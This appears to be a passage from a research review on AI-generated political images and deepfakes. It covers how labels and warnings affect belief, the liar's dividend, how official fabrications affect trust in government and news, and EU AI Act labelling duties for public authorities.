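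### Labels on text

Labels seem to matter less when the synthetic content is an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest nothing.

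The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by only 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label might have reduced the messages' persuasive effect by up to about a fifth, but probably not more. It also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

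Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that 92% of participants believed the label about who wrote the message. Older participants reacted more negatively to a message labelled as AI-written than to one labelled as human-written.

Results for news and other factual text are mixed. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that labels made headlines, even true ones, seem less accurate because readers assumed AI had written the whole article. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a more representative sample of British adults, also found lower perceived accuracy but limited other effects. But *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy* (Li and Yang, 2024) found no significant effect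 on perceived accuracy, credibility or sharing.

It makes sense that labels affect pictures more than arguments. Learning who wrote an argument for paying college athletes doesn't change how good the argument is. A photograph persuades people because they take it for a record of something that happened, and a label removes that reason to believe it. A label on the Levy Armstrong picture might make viewers doubt her tears, but it would probably do little to make them doubt the accompanying text, which called her a "far-left agitator".

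### Judging the person shown

People still hold a video against the person in it even when they know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three experiments, with hypotheses and analyses registered in advance.

In the first two experiments, American participants watched what looked like secretly filmed footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, talking to someone in a bar. In the script, included in the supplement to Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*, Carter admits to taking a bribe and says the money is in a safety deposit box in Jersey. For the deepfake version, software put a different actor's face on Carter. Before watching it, some participants read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group saw a version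 in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the first experiment, with 175 people, those who saw the deepfake after a warning averaged 0.87, while the control group averaged −0.40. The gap was 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Of the 75 people who had read the warning, 52 said they believed the video was a deepfake. More than half of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it.

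The second experiment, with 275 people, added genuine videos and a general warning that deepfakes exist. The third, with 223 people in Britain, replaced Carter with Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating a burger. The table shows how many people in each group thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason. In the second experiment's control group, 10.4% did.

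| Video | No warning | General warning | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Carter, genuine | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Palmer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Palmer, genuine | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The warning considerably reduced the deepfake's influence, although Clark and Lewandowsky emphasise the influence that remained. In their second experiment, the average guilt rating for the deepfake was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with a specific one, while the control group's average was −0.29. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the video's effect.

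The general warning lowered the guilt rating for the deepfake to 0.73 without making people more likely to think that the video was fake. It also lowered the rating for the genuine confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. People seem to have become less willing to rely on any video, which is a serious drawback if most of the videos they see are real. A specific warning wrongly attached to the genuine Carter video also made people less likely to find him guilty, so a platform that mislabels real footage could help someone who deserves the blame.

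A larger study has since produced similar results. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Britain with 1,250 people each. In a deepfake video, a witness accused a fictional politician of driving away after a car crash that seriously injured a woman. A deepfake warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt in both experiments, but the ratings stayed higher than those from a control group that read about the crash and saw no video.

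The warning also had a larger effect on whether people thought the video was fake than on how guilty they thought Whittaker was. Among those who saw the video in the first experiment, the warning explained about 27% of the variation in belief that the video was fake and 13% of the variation in judgments of guilt. In the second experiment, the figures were 18% and 6%.

All these targets were fictional, and people may judge invented characters more casually than real people. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues that used real politicians. In 2021, the researchers surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. Some of the Americans saw a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters.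 Some of the Dutch participants saw one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

Most viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. A fact-check shown straight after the video made people even less likely to believe it but did not repair the politician's reputation. The damage was greatest among the politician's supporters, since opponents already had little respect for the politician. The videos did not change viewers' wider political beliefs, and their effect on reputations had mostly faded by the end of the week.

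The fading is good news, but participants in the experiment saw the video only once or twice, and in the American sample a second viewing made the damage worse. If a government keeps posting about the same opponent, viewers may not go a week without seeing another post, so the damage may not fade.

### Why the influence continues

Psychologists documented this pattern long before deepfakes. They call it continued influence, meaning that information keeps affecting people's judgements after they know it is false. Clark and Lewandowsky cite, for example, research on jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence. Levy Armstrong's lawyer feared a similar effect on potential jurors in her case.

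One explanation is that people dislike gaps in their understanding of an event. The Whittaker video gives viewers an answer to the question of who drove the car. The warning discredits that answer without supplying another, so people may keep using the only one they have. Spearing and colleagues favour this account, though their experiments did not test it directly. If it is right, a correction should work better when it explains what really happened. Noem's original photograph does this for the Levy Armstrong picture. The Kharg Island video should also be fairly easy to correct once officials confirm that there was no attack, because viewers then have no explosion to explain.

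The gap explanation fits an unsolved crime better than Pelosi's reputation. Viewers thought she had never given the speech, so they had nothing to explain, but they still liked her less. Petrova suggests that people can reject a video as evidence and still absorb its emotional tone. This would help explain why ridicule can harm its target without deceiving anyone, and why an AI label on an obviously fake insult might achieve little. A label corrects a belief about where a picture came from, but an unpleasant association with a person does not depend on that belief.

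Viewers may also give more weight to what they see in a video than to a platform's label. In the first Carter experiment, 52 of the warned viewers believed the video was fake. Of these, 42% mentioned the warning as a reason, while 62% mentioned something in the video itself, such as visual flaws. Relying on visual flaws is worrying because they are disappearing and people are poor at finding them. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British study in which only 21.6% of participants picked out the deepfake from five videos, close to the 20% expected from random guessing.

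The effect in the Carter experiments may be partly artificial. Carter and the deepfake were both part of an invented story, so participants might reasonably have thought that the researchers would not write a bribery plot about an innocent man. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this could explain some of the result, although no participant's written answers suggested it. The study of Pelosi and Buma does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that the effect exists outside invented scenarios, at least for reputations and over a few days.

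### What a missing label means

If labels were complete, viewers could safely assume that an unlabelled picture was not synthetic. Since they are incomplete, the right conclusion depends on how common synthetic pictures are and how many of them have labels. If *s* is the share of pictures that are synthetic, *r* is the share of those that have labels, and no genuine picture has a label by mistake, then

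chance that an unlabelled picture is synthetic = *s*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *sr*)

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 pictures are synthetic. If half of the 200 have labels, 100 of the 900 unlabelled pictures are synthetic, or about 11%. The table shows how this share changes with the labelling rate. The 33% row uses a real figure from an audit cited in *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), which found platform labels on 33% of expert-identified deepfakes.

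| Synthetic pictures with labels | Unlabelled pictures per 1,000 | Of these, synthetic | Chance that an unlabelled picture is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 10% | 980 | 180 | 18% |
| 33% | 934 | 134 | 14% |
| 50% | 900 | 100 | 11% |
| 90% | 820 | 20 | 2% |

At a labelling rate of 10%, the missing label tells viewers almost nothing. Even at 50%, one unlabelled picture in nine is synthetic.

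Researchers worry that viewers will take a missing label as evidence that content is real. In fact-checking experiments, people trusted unmarked false stories more when other false stories carried a warning, which is known as the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar but small effect with AI labels. People who had seen labels on some images rated the unlabelled ones as more authentic by roughly 0.05 standard deviations, about a fifth of the labels' direct effect.

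Participants were right to trust unlabelled images a little more, although they did not know how many images were synthetic or labelled. Half of the 12 images in the experiment were synthetic, and three of those six had labels. Of the nine unlabelled images, three were synthetic, so the chance that an unlabelled image was synthetic had fallen from 50% to 33%.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a more serious mistake. In the group that saw correct labels, every picture without a label was a photograph. But half of the photographs came with false claims, and participants believed those claims more often than people who saw no labels did. They had taken the missing label as a sign that the claim was true. A ministry that put a false caption on a genuine photograph would benefit from this mistake. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect with headlines, so it may be limited to pictures, or it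 may depend on how researchers present the task.

The formula can also mislead when a government labels its jokes but not its fabrications. An official account might post 800 genuine photographs and 200 synthetic pictures, of which 150 are obvious cartoons and 50 are realistic fabrications. If it labels only the cartoons, 75% of the synthetic pictures have labels, and only 50 of the 850 unlabelled pictures, about 6%, are synthetic.

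The apparent success comes from labelling cartoons, which viewers could already recognise. Of the 850 pictures that look like photographs, 50 are fabrications, the same as before the labels were added, so viewers have learned nothing from the labels about the pictures that might fool them. The labels will have done harm if viewers notice how diligently the cartoons are labelled and trust the other pictures more as a result.

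### When the publisher is the viewer's own government

None of these experiments showed people a label on a post from their own government. Höltervennhoff et al. and Pawelczyk et al. blurred the account names so that the poster's reputation would not affect the answers. Wittenberg et al. did not ask what participants thought of the person who posted the image. Applying the results to official fabrications therefore means extrapolating from anonymous posts and mostly fictional people to a publisher that viewers know and may have voted for.

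The closest evidence comes from the second Whittaker experiment, in which a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The warning reduced ratings of Whittaker's guilt more when the witness was the doctor, probably because the doctor's accusation had initially influenced viewers more, leaving more for the warning to undo. By the same logic, a label might reduce a fabrication's influence more when a ministry published it than when an obscure page did.

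However, the voiceover described the person in the video, not its publisher. A government can also call a label biased and ask its supporters to ignore it, which a fictional witness cannot do. Fact-check labels seem to reduce belief even among people inclined to see them as biased, according to research that Wittenberg and colleagues cite. But the experiments on AI labels were poor tests of whether political loyalty changes a label's effect. Gallegos and colleagues found no difference between parties, but they had chosen policies that few people had strong views about, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues avoided posts that clearly leaned left or right.

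Viewers' trust in a label might also depend on who issues it. The warning in the Carter experiments seemed to come from a social media platform. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest testing whether people respond differently to a warning from the video's creator, an independent fact-checker, the police or a government.

Governments could label their own posts, as Viktor Orbán did, but they have a reason not to. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, even when disclosure was mandatory. A press office that discloses its AI use may therefore be trusted less than one that hides it, at least until someone exposes the deception.

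Even if every viewer accepted an AI label, an official post would keep some of its influence, because a government's decision to publish a picture is itself information. Someone who learned that the Kharg Island video was synthetic would know that it was not footage of an attack, but could reasonably conclude that the president was willing to threaten one. Someone who knew the tears were fake might still assume that the White House would not mock a defendant without strong evidence against her. That assumption could be wrong, but it does not depend on the picture being real, so an AI label would not correct it.

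The Levy Armstrong picture raises another problem, because the arrest it showed was real. Most of the experiments paired AI images with entirely false claims, so a viewer who rejected the whole post was right. Here, an "AI-generated" label might make some people doubt the arrest itself, much as participants in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues doubted true claims that came with AI images. Others might assume that someone had only adjusted the colours. A label that said "her expression has been changed" would prevent both mistakes.

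LeeYouk built a system in which creators mark the altered part of an image and explain why they changed it. Fifteen viewers tried it on pictures of the conflict between the United States and Iran. They said they noticed partial edits more, but approving of a disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed. With so few participants, the study tests the design but cannot measure how much belief would change.

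The labels platforms use are also easier to miss than most of those in the experiments. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video. Wittenberg and colleagues used a small banner below the image, and some participants said they had not noticed it at first, even though they were looking at only one post. A Community Note may appear hours after most people have seen the picture. If a label lowers belief by 0.25 standard deviations among people who notice it, but only 40% of viewers do, the average effect across the audience is 0.10 standard deviations.

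Because deepfakes can still influence viewers who have been warned about them, Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that platforms and lawmakers should consider removing or prohibiting them. The case for removal is weaker for the Kharg Island video, where the main danger was that people would believe the attack was real, and a prompt, prominent label could have prevented much of that. It is stronger for the Levy Armstrong picture, because the image can harm a defendant even when viewers know it is false. Even then, a platform could leave the post up but cover the altered photograph with Noem's original.

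## What official fabrications do to trust in government and in real evidence

People who learn that a government has faked a picture may discount its next post. They may also begin to doubt flood warnings, press photographs or a genuine video of a police shooting, although the government faked none of these. Trust in a government's posts, in its warnings and in evidence from other sources can change separately, and sometimes in opposite directions, although critics often call all of this an erosion of trust.

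### What a fabrication could change

Official fabrications would most directly affect trust in the government that published them. Anyone who discovers that the White House altered an arrest photograph has a reason to doubt the next photograph it posts. A fabrication that nobody detects does the government no harm and may even make it more popular. The effect also depends on how much the viewer trusted the White House before, because trust cannot fall in someone who already believed nothing it published.

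Trust in official information in general could also fall. A weather service or election office may have had no part in the fabrication, but it belongs to the same state and may have the same grey badge on X. Some viewers will trust every agency less. Others may rely more on the weather service because the press office does not run it.

Trust in news could fall if people decide they can't believe any picture, including those in newspapers. It could also rise, because journalists often establish what really happened. The government's supporters may resent a newspaper that exposes a fake more than the officials who posted it.

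A viewer who has seen enough fakes may dismiss a real video no matter who published it, especially if it shows something unwelcome.

National polls can miss these changes when the government's supporters and opponents react in opposite ways. Suppose a fabrication lowers trust in the government by 10 points among the 40% of people who oppose it, and raises trust by 10 points among the 40% who support it and enjoy seeing an enemy humiliated. The national average would stay the same, but the gap between the two groups would grow by 20 points. If the opponents' trust were already at the bottom of the scale, the average would rise. Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda at Georgetown University, considers this kind of split the main risk. She told Mother Jones, in *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?*, that people come to judge whether something is true "based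 on who says it".

### Trust in the government that publishes

No published experiment seems to have shown people a fabrication by their own government, revealed that it was fake, and then measured their trust in that government. This is the main gap in the research on official fabrications. *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy* (Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca, 2025), a registered trial with about 3,500 Australians, varies who investigates AI falsehoods after an imaginary election. It will not fill the gap because the government is not the source of the falsehoods, and the registry entry gives no results.

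The best-known numbers come from an experiment in which the fabrication targeted the government. In *False failures, real distrust*, Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 Americans and 310 Singaporeans in June 2023. Some participants saw an AI-generated image of a collapsed bridge in Detroit or western Singapore, presented as a social media post. The control group saw no image. Everyone then rated the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 to 5.

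Americans who saw the image of the collapsed bridge had an average distrust score of 3.48, against 3.19 in the control group, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. In Singapore the averages were 2.46 and 2.51, with no detectable difference. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a polarised media system makes Americans quicker to blame their government, while Singapore's media are closer to the state and its government is highly trusted. Among the Americans who saw the image, those with more education expressed less distrust.

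The contrast between the countries is weaker than it looks. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that even if Americans and Singaporeans reacted identically, a gap this large would appear by chance 7 or 8 times in 100. The control group also saw no picture, so a real photograph of a collapsed bridge might have raised distrust just as much. The experiment shows that bad news about a government can hurt it even when the news is false. A government that fabricates a flattering picture takes a different risk, which is that people will find out.

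Research on political parties comes closer, because the deceiver is known. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) first asked 1,199 Americans about various uses of AI in campaigns. In 68% to 69% of responses, people considered deepfakes a violation of norms, whether they attacked an opponent or flattered the candidate. In June 2024, the researchers then divided 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents into groups that read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, read about such use by Republican candidates, or read nothing.

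Participants disapproved of the deception even when their own party was responsible. But they did not rate the guilty party less favourably afterwards, whether they supported it, opposed it or were independents, and further tests ruled out any substantial change. People seem to have blamed the technology instead. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, 38% of those who read about deceptive campaigns supported a complete stop to AI development, compared with 29% of the control group.

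This is some evidence that a government could publish fabrications without losing much support. It is weaker evidence about trust, because people can support a party and still not believe its photographs. The participants also read short descriptions of deception, which may anger them less than discovering that a picture has fooled them.

The public may punish leaders more for lying about war. *Limited Spin* (Maxey, 2021) reports three survey experiments in which respondents penalized presidents politically for misleading the public about military action, even when the operation succeeded. The penalty depended partly on the president's party and the respondent's own. *Who Punishes Leaders for Lying About the Use of Force?* (2023) adds that people who find lying more acceptable in everyday life are less willing to punish a leader for it.

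The Kharg Island video falls between these lines of research. It misrepresented a military action, and Maxey's participants punished that kind of misrepresentation. But many supporters may have accepted Vice President Vance's explanation that the video was a message to Iran, which allowed them to avoid concluding that the president had lied.

Opinion polls cover a president's actual posts, though they measure approval and not trust. YouGov surveyed 1,091 adult citizens on 20–22 October 2025, showing them three videos from Trump's Truth Social account and asking whether they approved of his posting them (*Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos posted by President*, 2025).

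| Video | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump drops sewage on protesters from a jet | 70% disapprove, 19% approve | 96% disapprove | 72% disapprove | 43% disapprove, 42% approve |
| FBI agents arrest Barack Obama | 69% disapprove, 21% approve | 95% disapprove | 73% disapprove | 38% disapprove, 48% approve |
| Gaza rebuilt with a golden statue of Trump | 66% disapprove, 20% approve | 93% disapprove | 71% disapprove | 35% disapprove, 45% approve |

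Republicans were less negative about the Obama video than about the jet video, although Obama's arrest is the most plausible of the three scenarios. They chose "funny" most often to describe the jet video. Republicans who laugh at it have no reason to trust Trump less, and Democrats who find it offensive probably did not trust him to begin with. Independents' opinions could change the most, and over 70% of them disapproved of each video. Only 36% of respondents had watched the jet video before YouGov showed it to them, and only 15% had watched the Obama video, which limits how much either could have changed national opinion.

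Partisan loyalty may matter less when the fabricator is a foreign government. *Reactions to China-linked Fake News* describes an experiment in which people in Taiwan read a real rumour and its rebuttal. Neither text mentioned China, but readers could suspect it was behind the rumour. After seeing the rebuttal, participants across the political spectrum were more inclined to support independence. An Iranian embassy that publishes a fabrication for Americans risks a similar reaction, whereas a president who publishes one at home can expect roughly half the country to excuse it.

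### Trust in official information

China also provides the closest evidence on whether one official falsehood damages the credibility of later official statements. Governments often dismiss embarrassing news as a false rumour and later have to admit it was true. Big Think gives the example of Li Wenliang, the doctor whom Chinese officials reprimanded for "spreading rumors" about the virus that causes COVID-19. Li died of the disease, and the government later declared him a martyr.

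In *When “Fake News” Becomes Real*, Wang and Huang (2020) used a survey experiment and a follow-up survey to study government denials of news that later turned out to be true. At first, participants who read the denials were less likely to believe the news. When the news turned out to be true, participants became less willing to believe a similar denial in future and less satisfied with the government.

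A fabricated picture resembles a false denial in that the government has lied and others can prove it, so the experiment's result makes it plausible that people will be more likely to doubt the White House's next disputed photograph. But Chinese citizens expect official denials to be factual, while some of Trump's followers expect entertainment and may not see a fake as a breach of trust. The experiment also concerned denials, so it provides little evidence about whether distrust would spread to an agency as remote from the lie as a weather service.

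The spread of distrust to genuine messages would do the most damage in emergency warnings. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites a study of crisis messages in which telling university students about the source had a slightly negative but statistically insignificant effect on whether they accepted the message. Disclosing that a warning uses AI might therefore do little harm, at least among students. Nobody seems to have tested whether people are less likely to obey a genuine warning after catching the same government in a fabrication.

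People who learn that one picture was altered may suspect others without any new evidence. Mother Jones reported that after the Levy Armstrong case, EFF asked whether the administration had also altered photographs relating to the president's health, or military images that might justify a war. EFF did not claim to have found such alterations, but a government that has altered one photograph will have trouble using others to answer these questions.

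In the United States, trust in official information was already low. GovTech's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* reports a survey of 1,501 adults in which 31% trusted information from the US government and 37% trusted AI searches to provide reliable information. This suggests that further fabrications may affect the average American less than they would in a country where most people believe official statements, although one survey cannot show whether trust had fallen, or why.

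### Trust in news

Lower trust in news can coexist with higher demand for it, as an experiment at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* shows. The newspaper drew randomly chosen readers' attention to how hard it is to tell AI-generated images from real ones. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) found that this raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered trust in news, including the newspaper itself, by 0.1 standard deviations.

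The same readers' daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards. Five months later, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher, which meant the rate at which subscribers left had fallen by about a third. Campante and colleagues attribute this to the relative value of a reliable source, since a newspaper becomes more useful when readers lose a little confidence in it but a lot in everything else.

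Unlike most research on deepfakes, the experiment measured people's behavior as well as their survey answers. But the participants already read a serious newspaper, so they had a news source to turn to when they became worried. People who get their news from a social media feed may respond to the same worry by giving up. The newspaper also warned participants about AI in general, without accusing the German government of anything. A reader who learns that a minister faked a photograph might value independent reporting even more, or might decide the newspaper is part of a campaign against the minister.

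Newspapers can also lose standing when readers wrongly suspect them. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) asked 2,870 British adults to read a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Participants saw either the original agency photograph or a closely matched image from OpenAI's DALL·E, with or without a line identifying its source. They could then sign up for the outlet's newsletter.

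Among readers who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% said AI had made it, close to the 45.8% who said so among those who saw the AI image without a label. These readers were in effect guessing. Adding the photographer's credit lowered the share who mistook the real photograph for AI only to 42.9%.

The pictures made almost no difference to average demand for the newsletter. In the group that saw the uncredited photograph, 36.5% wanted it, compared with 37.0% to 39.3% in the other groups. But demand and the outlet's perceived quality were about 10 percentage points lower among people who believed that a picture came from AI, even when the photograph was real.

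Official fabrications could do serious harm if they make people suspect more pictures, because honest publishers would suffer for fakes they did not make. The experiment does not establish this, however. Adena and colleagues could randomly assign the pictures but not the suspicions, and readers who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect it of using AI. Participants also answered the question about AI only after deciding on the newsletter.

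False stories may even help a government and hurt the press. Mother Jones mentions earlier research in which exposure to fake news lowered trust in the media and raised trust in government. That research concerned fake news from any source, but it suggests that a government that publishes fabrications does not necessarily suffer most from the confusion it causes.

### The liar's dividend

In 2019, the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by dismissing authentic evidence as fake. They argued that this excuse becomes more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes. Someone who says "AI made that" can succeed without proving it if enough people are left unsure.

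On 2 September 2025, a Fox News correspondent showed Trump a video, already circulating online, of someone throwing black bags out of a White House window. Trump called it "probably AI-generated" and said that the windows were too heavy to open. He also told reporters, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI." Officials had told reporters a few hours earlier that the video showed a contractor doing regular maintenance, according to Smith (2025), in *Trump says the video of garbage bags dropped out of a White*. The incident was minor, but the president's false account left the public with two conflicting official explanations of the same video.

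The same day, Trump released footage of a US military strike on a boat that his administration said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Freddy Ñáñez, Venezuela's communications minister, suggested that the video was made with AI. The strike was real, but Trump's account had posted the AI-generated video of Obama's arrest six weeks earlier, which made the suggestion less absurd than it would otherwise have been.

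A simple calculation shows how official fabrications could make such denials more effective. Suppose politicians always cry "fake" when a damaging video really is fake, and do so half the time when it is genuine. If viewers think that 2% of such videos are fake, a denial raises the chance that this one is fake to about 4%:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.04

If viewers have come to think that 20% are fake, the same denial raises the chance to 33%:

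0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

The denial is no more honest in the second case, but it now creates serious doubt. The tactic has a limit, though, because a politician who calls every damaging video fake, genuine or not, gives a careful listener no information. The listener's estimate of the chance that a video is fake should stay at 2% in the first case and 20% in the second.

Real audiences are more forgiving of liars than this suggests, at least when the evidence is written. Starting in February 2021, political scientists ran five experiments with 15,287 Americans. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then read a false denial. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed the politician's opponents.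 The control group read no response.

After written reports, the denials raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when they stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when they blamed opponents. These false denials worked better than apologising. In the first experiment, 44% of the control group opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who had read a denial. Blaming opponents also won over some supporters of the other party.

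Video was much harder to deny. Stressing uncertainty did not help politicians whom participants had watched on video. Blaming opponents helped in only one of two experiments, by 0.14 standard deviations. That experiment took place in November 2022, before anyone could make convincing video from a typed request, so people may be more willing to believe denials of real video today. In a further test, fact-checking eliminated the gains from lying.

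The denials did not consistently make people doubt the scandal, and they generally did not affect trust in the media. Some participants apparently accepted that the politician had said the words but supported the politician anyway. A denial may work by giving supporters something to repeat or making the politician look combative.

### When people doubt real footage

People can reject real footage even when no politician has called it fake. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested whether warning viewers that deepfakes exist would help them detect one. In the first of two experiments in 2020, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional treatment. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Some also saw a general warning about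 deepfakes above the video.

Among those who watched the deepfake, the warning raised the share who thought it was fake from 24.2% to 35.4%, but it also made people doubt the real recording. Participants could not tell the two apart, with or without the warning.

The second experiment used genuine footage from 2002 in which Mitt Romney promised to protect abortion rights. All 1,925 participants knew Romney was a Republican, so the promise was likely to surprise them. The warning made those who read it more likely to think the video was fake, and also affected which policies they associated with Romney. Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning had a similar effect on a genuine confession.

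Official fabrications could have the same effect, since each news report about one reminds readers that convincing fakes exist. This is a guess, because Ternovski and colleagues tested the effect of a warning, not a scandal. News reports also name the publisher, so readers might doubt only what that publisher releases.

When a Sudanese politician dismissed a real recording as AI-generated, most of the popular comments on his statement expressed distrust. The recording, leaked in 2023, captured Mubarak Ardol and two others expressing controversial views about the country's 2018 revolution. Ardol claimed in a joint statement on X that AI had produced it, and argued that anyone could now imitate a voice. Investigations found that the recording was authentic. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments under the statement and found that 91.4%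 expressed distrust of it and 1.9% expressed belief.

Commenters gave sensible reasons, such as the overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes, which they thought AI could not yet imitate. Those reasons have probably weakened as the tools have improved. Others simply distrusted Ardol. For comparison, Mohamed examined 106 comments on a post by an Israeli news presenter who had shared an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. Of these commenters, 82.1% distrusted the post too, but they mentioned AI in only about a tenth of their reasons. More of them attacked the presenter's motives, and some accepted the recording and defended what Burhan appeared to say.

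The commenters were right both times, but often because they disliked the person posting, a method that fails when a disliked person is right. The most-liked comments also come from people who enjoy political argument and whose views won approval, so they don't measure how many quiet readers came away unsure. Sudan's own authorities have added to the confusion. The ruling Sovereign Council has circulated an AI-generated video on its official accounts, and national television has shared an AI-generated recording of the army's enemies conspiring.

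Other evidence shows that people doubt real events, but not how often or why. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, an analysis of tweets about deepfakes and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, found users calling real images deepfakes and applying the word to any information they disliked. In a May 2026 poll reported in Michigan Public's *New poll finds a majority of Americans unsure if attempts on Trump's* (2026), 30% of Americans thought that at least one of three attempts on Trump's life was staged. Conspiracy theories about assassinations are much older than AI, so the poll alone is poor evidence that synthetic media caused the doubt.

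### Whether distrust is damage or good judgement

Experts who say official fabrication erodes trust are mostly predicting that it will. Michael Spikes told Huamani that the White House's posts are eroding trust in the federal government and worsening existing distrust of news organisations and universities. DiResta thinks the posts meant to deceive reinforce the message that the government cannot be trusted. Dmytro Iarovyi, a Ukrainian researcher of disinformation, worries more about exhaustion. He told Mother Jones that people who face constant falsehoods spend more time checking basic facts or stop trying.

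These accounts are plausible, and Iarovyi's draws on his country's long experience of Russian propaganda, but none includes a measurement of trust before and after an official fabrication. Conference notes on snurb.info describe a survey of about 1,200 Americans in which those who thought AI disinformation was widespread were also more cynical about politics. This may be because cynical people are more likely to assume that disinformation is widespread.

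The prediction also assumes that losing trust is bad, but that depends on whether the trust was deserved. If the White House publishes a false photograph, people are right to believe its photographs a little less, and it would be worse if they trusted them as much as before. Jungherr and colleagues' finding that deceptive parties lose no support is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because voters may see the deception and do nothing about it.

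When an official account posts some fabrications, it makes sense to trust its pictures a little less overall and to direct most of the doubt at the kinds of pictures it fabricated. Suppose the account posts 200 realistic pictures in a year and 10 are fabrications. Someone who knows this should be about 95% confident that a typical picture is genuine. If all 10 are among the account's 40 pictures of arrests and military action, confidence in those 40 should fall to 75%, while the pictures of factory visits deserve as much trust as before. Someone who dismisses everything the account posts will be wrong about 190 genuine pictures.

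Researchers cannot tell these reactions apart from an average trust score. They would have to measure whether people have become better at separating a source's true items from its false ones. By that standard, the warnings that Ternovski and colleagues tested did harm, because they lowered belief in real and fake videos alike. The German readers seem to have adjusted more sensibly, since they became slightly more sceptical and then spent more time with a source that employs people to check.

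Distrust can be reasonable and still hurt people. If officials order 100,000 residents to leave before a flood, and earlier fabrications have reduced the share who obey from 80% to 77%, another 3,000 people will stay in danger. Their reasoning may be sound, because the government giving the order has lied to them before. Officials who urged them to trust official sources would be asking them to ignore good evidence. The Kharg Island video could cause the same problem. If Trump one day posts genuine footage of a strike on the oil terminal, tanker crews nearby will have good reason to wait for confirmation, and they could die while they wait.

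## What the law requires of a government that publishes synthetic media

A legal duty to label synthetic media restrains a government only if it covers public bodies and someone is willing to enforce it against them. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to meeting both conditions. Labelling rules in China, India and California mostly bind technology companies, and no general US federal statute requires the White House to label an AI-generated picture. American law limits what federal offices spend on propaganda and what prosecutors say about defendants, but neither limit fits the picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong well.

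### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic images, video, audio and text. Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, no later than when people first see it. Under the Act, a picture is a deepfake if it resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, so a cartoon of a minister as a knight does not need this disclosure.

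The definition of a deployer explicitly includes public authorities and exempts only personal, non-professional use. A ministry therefore has the same duty as an advertising agency. A prime minister's threat against another country would hardly count as non-professional, even if it were posted on a personal account.

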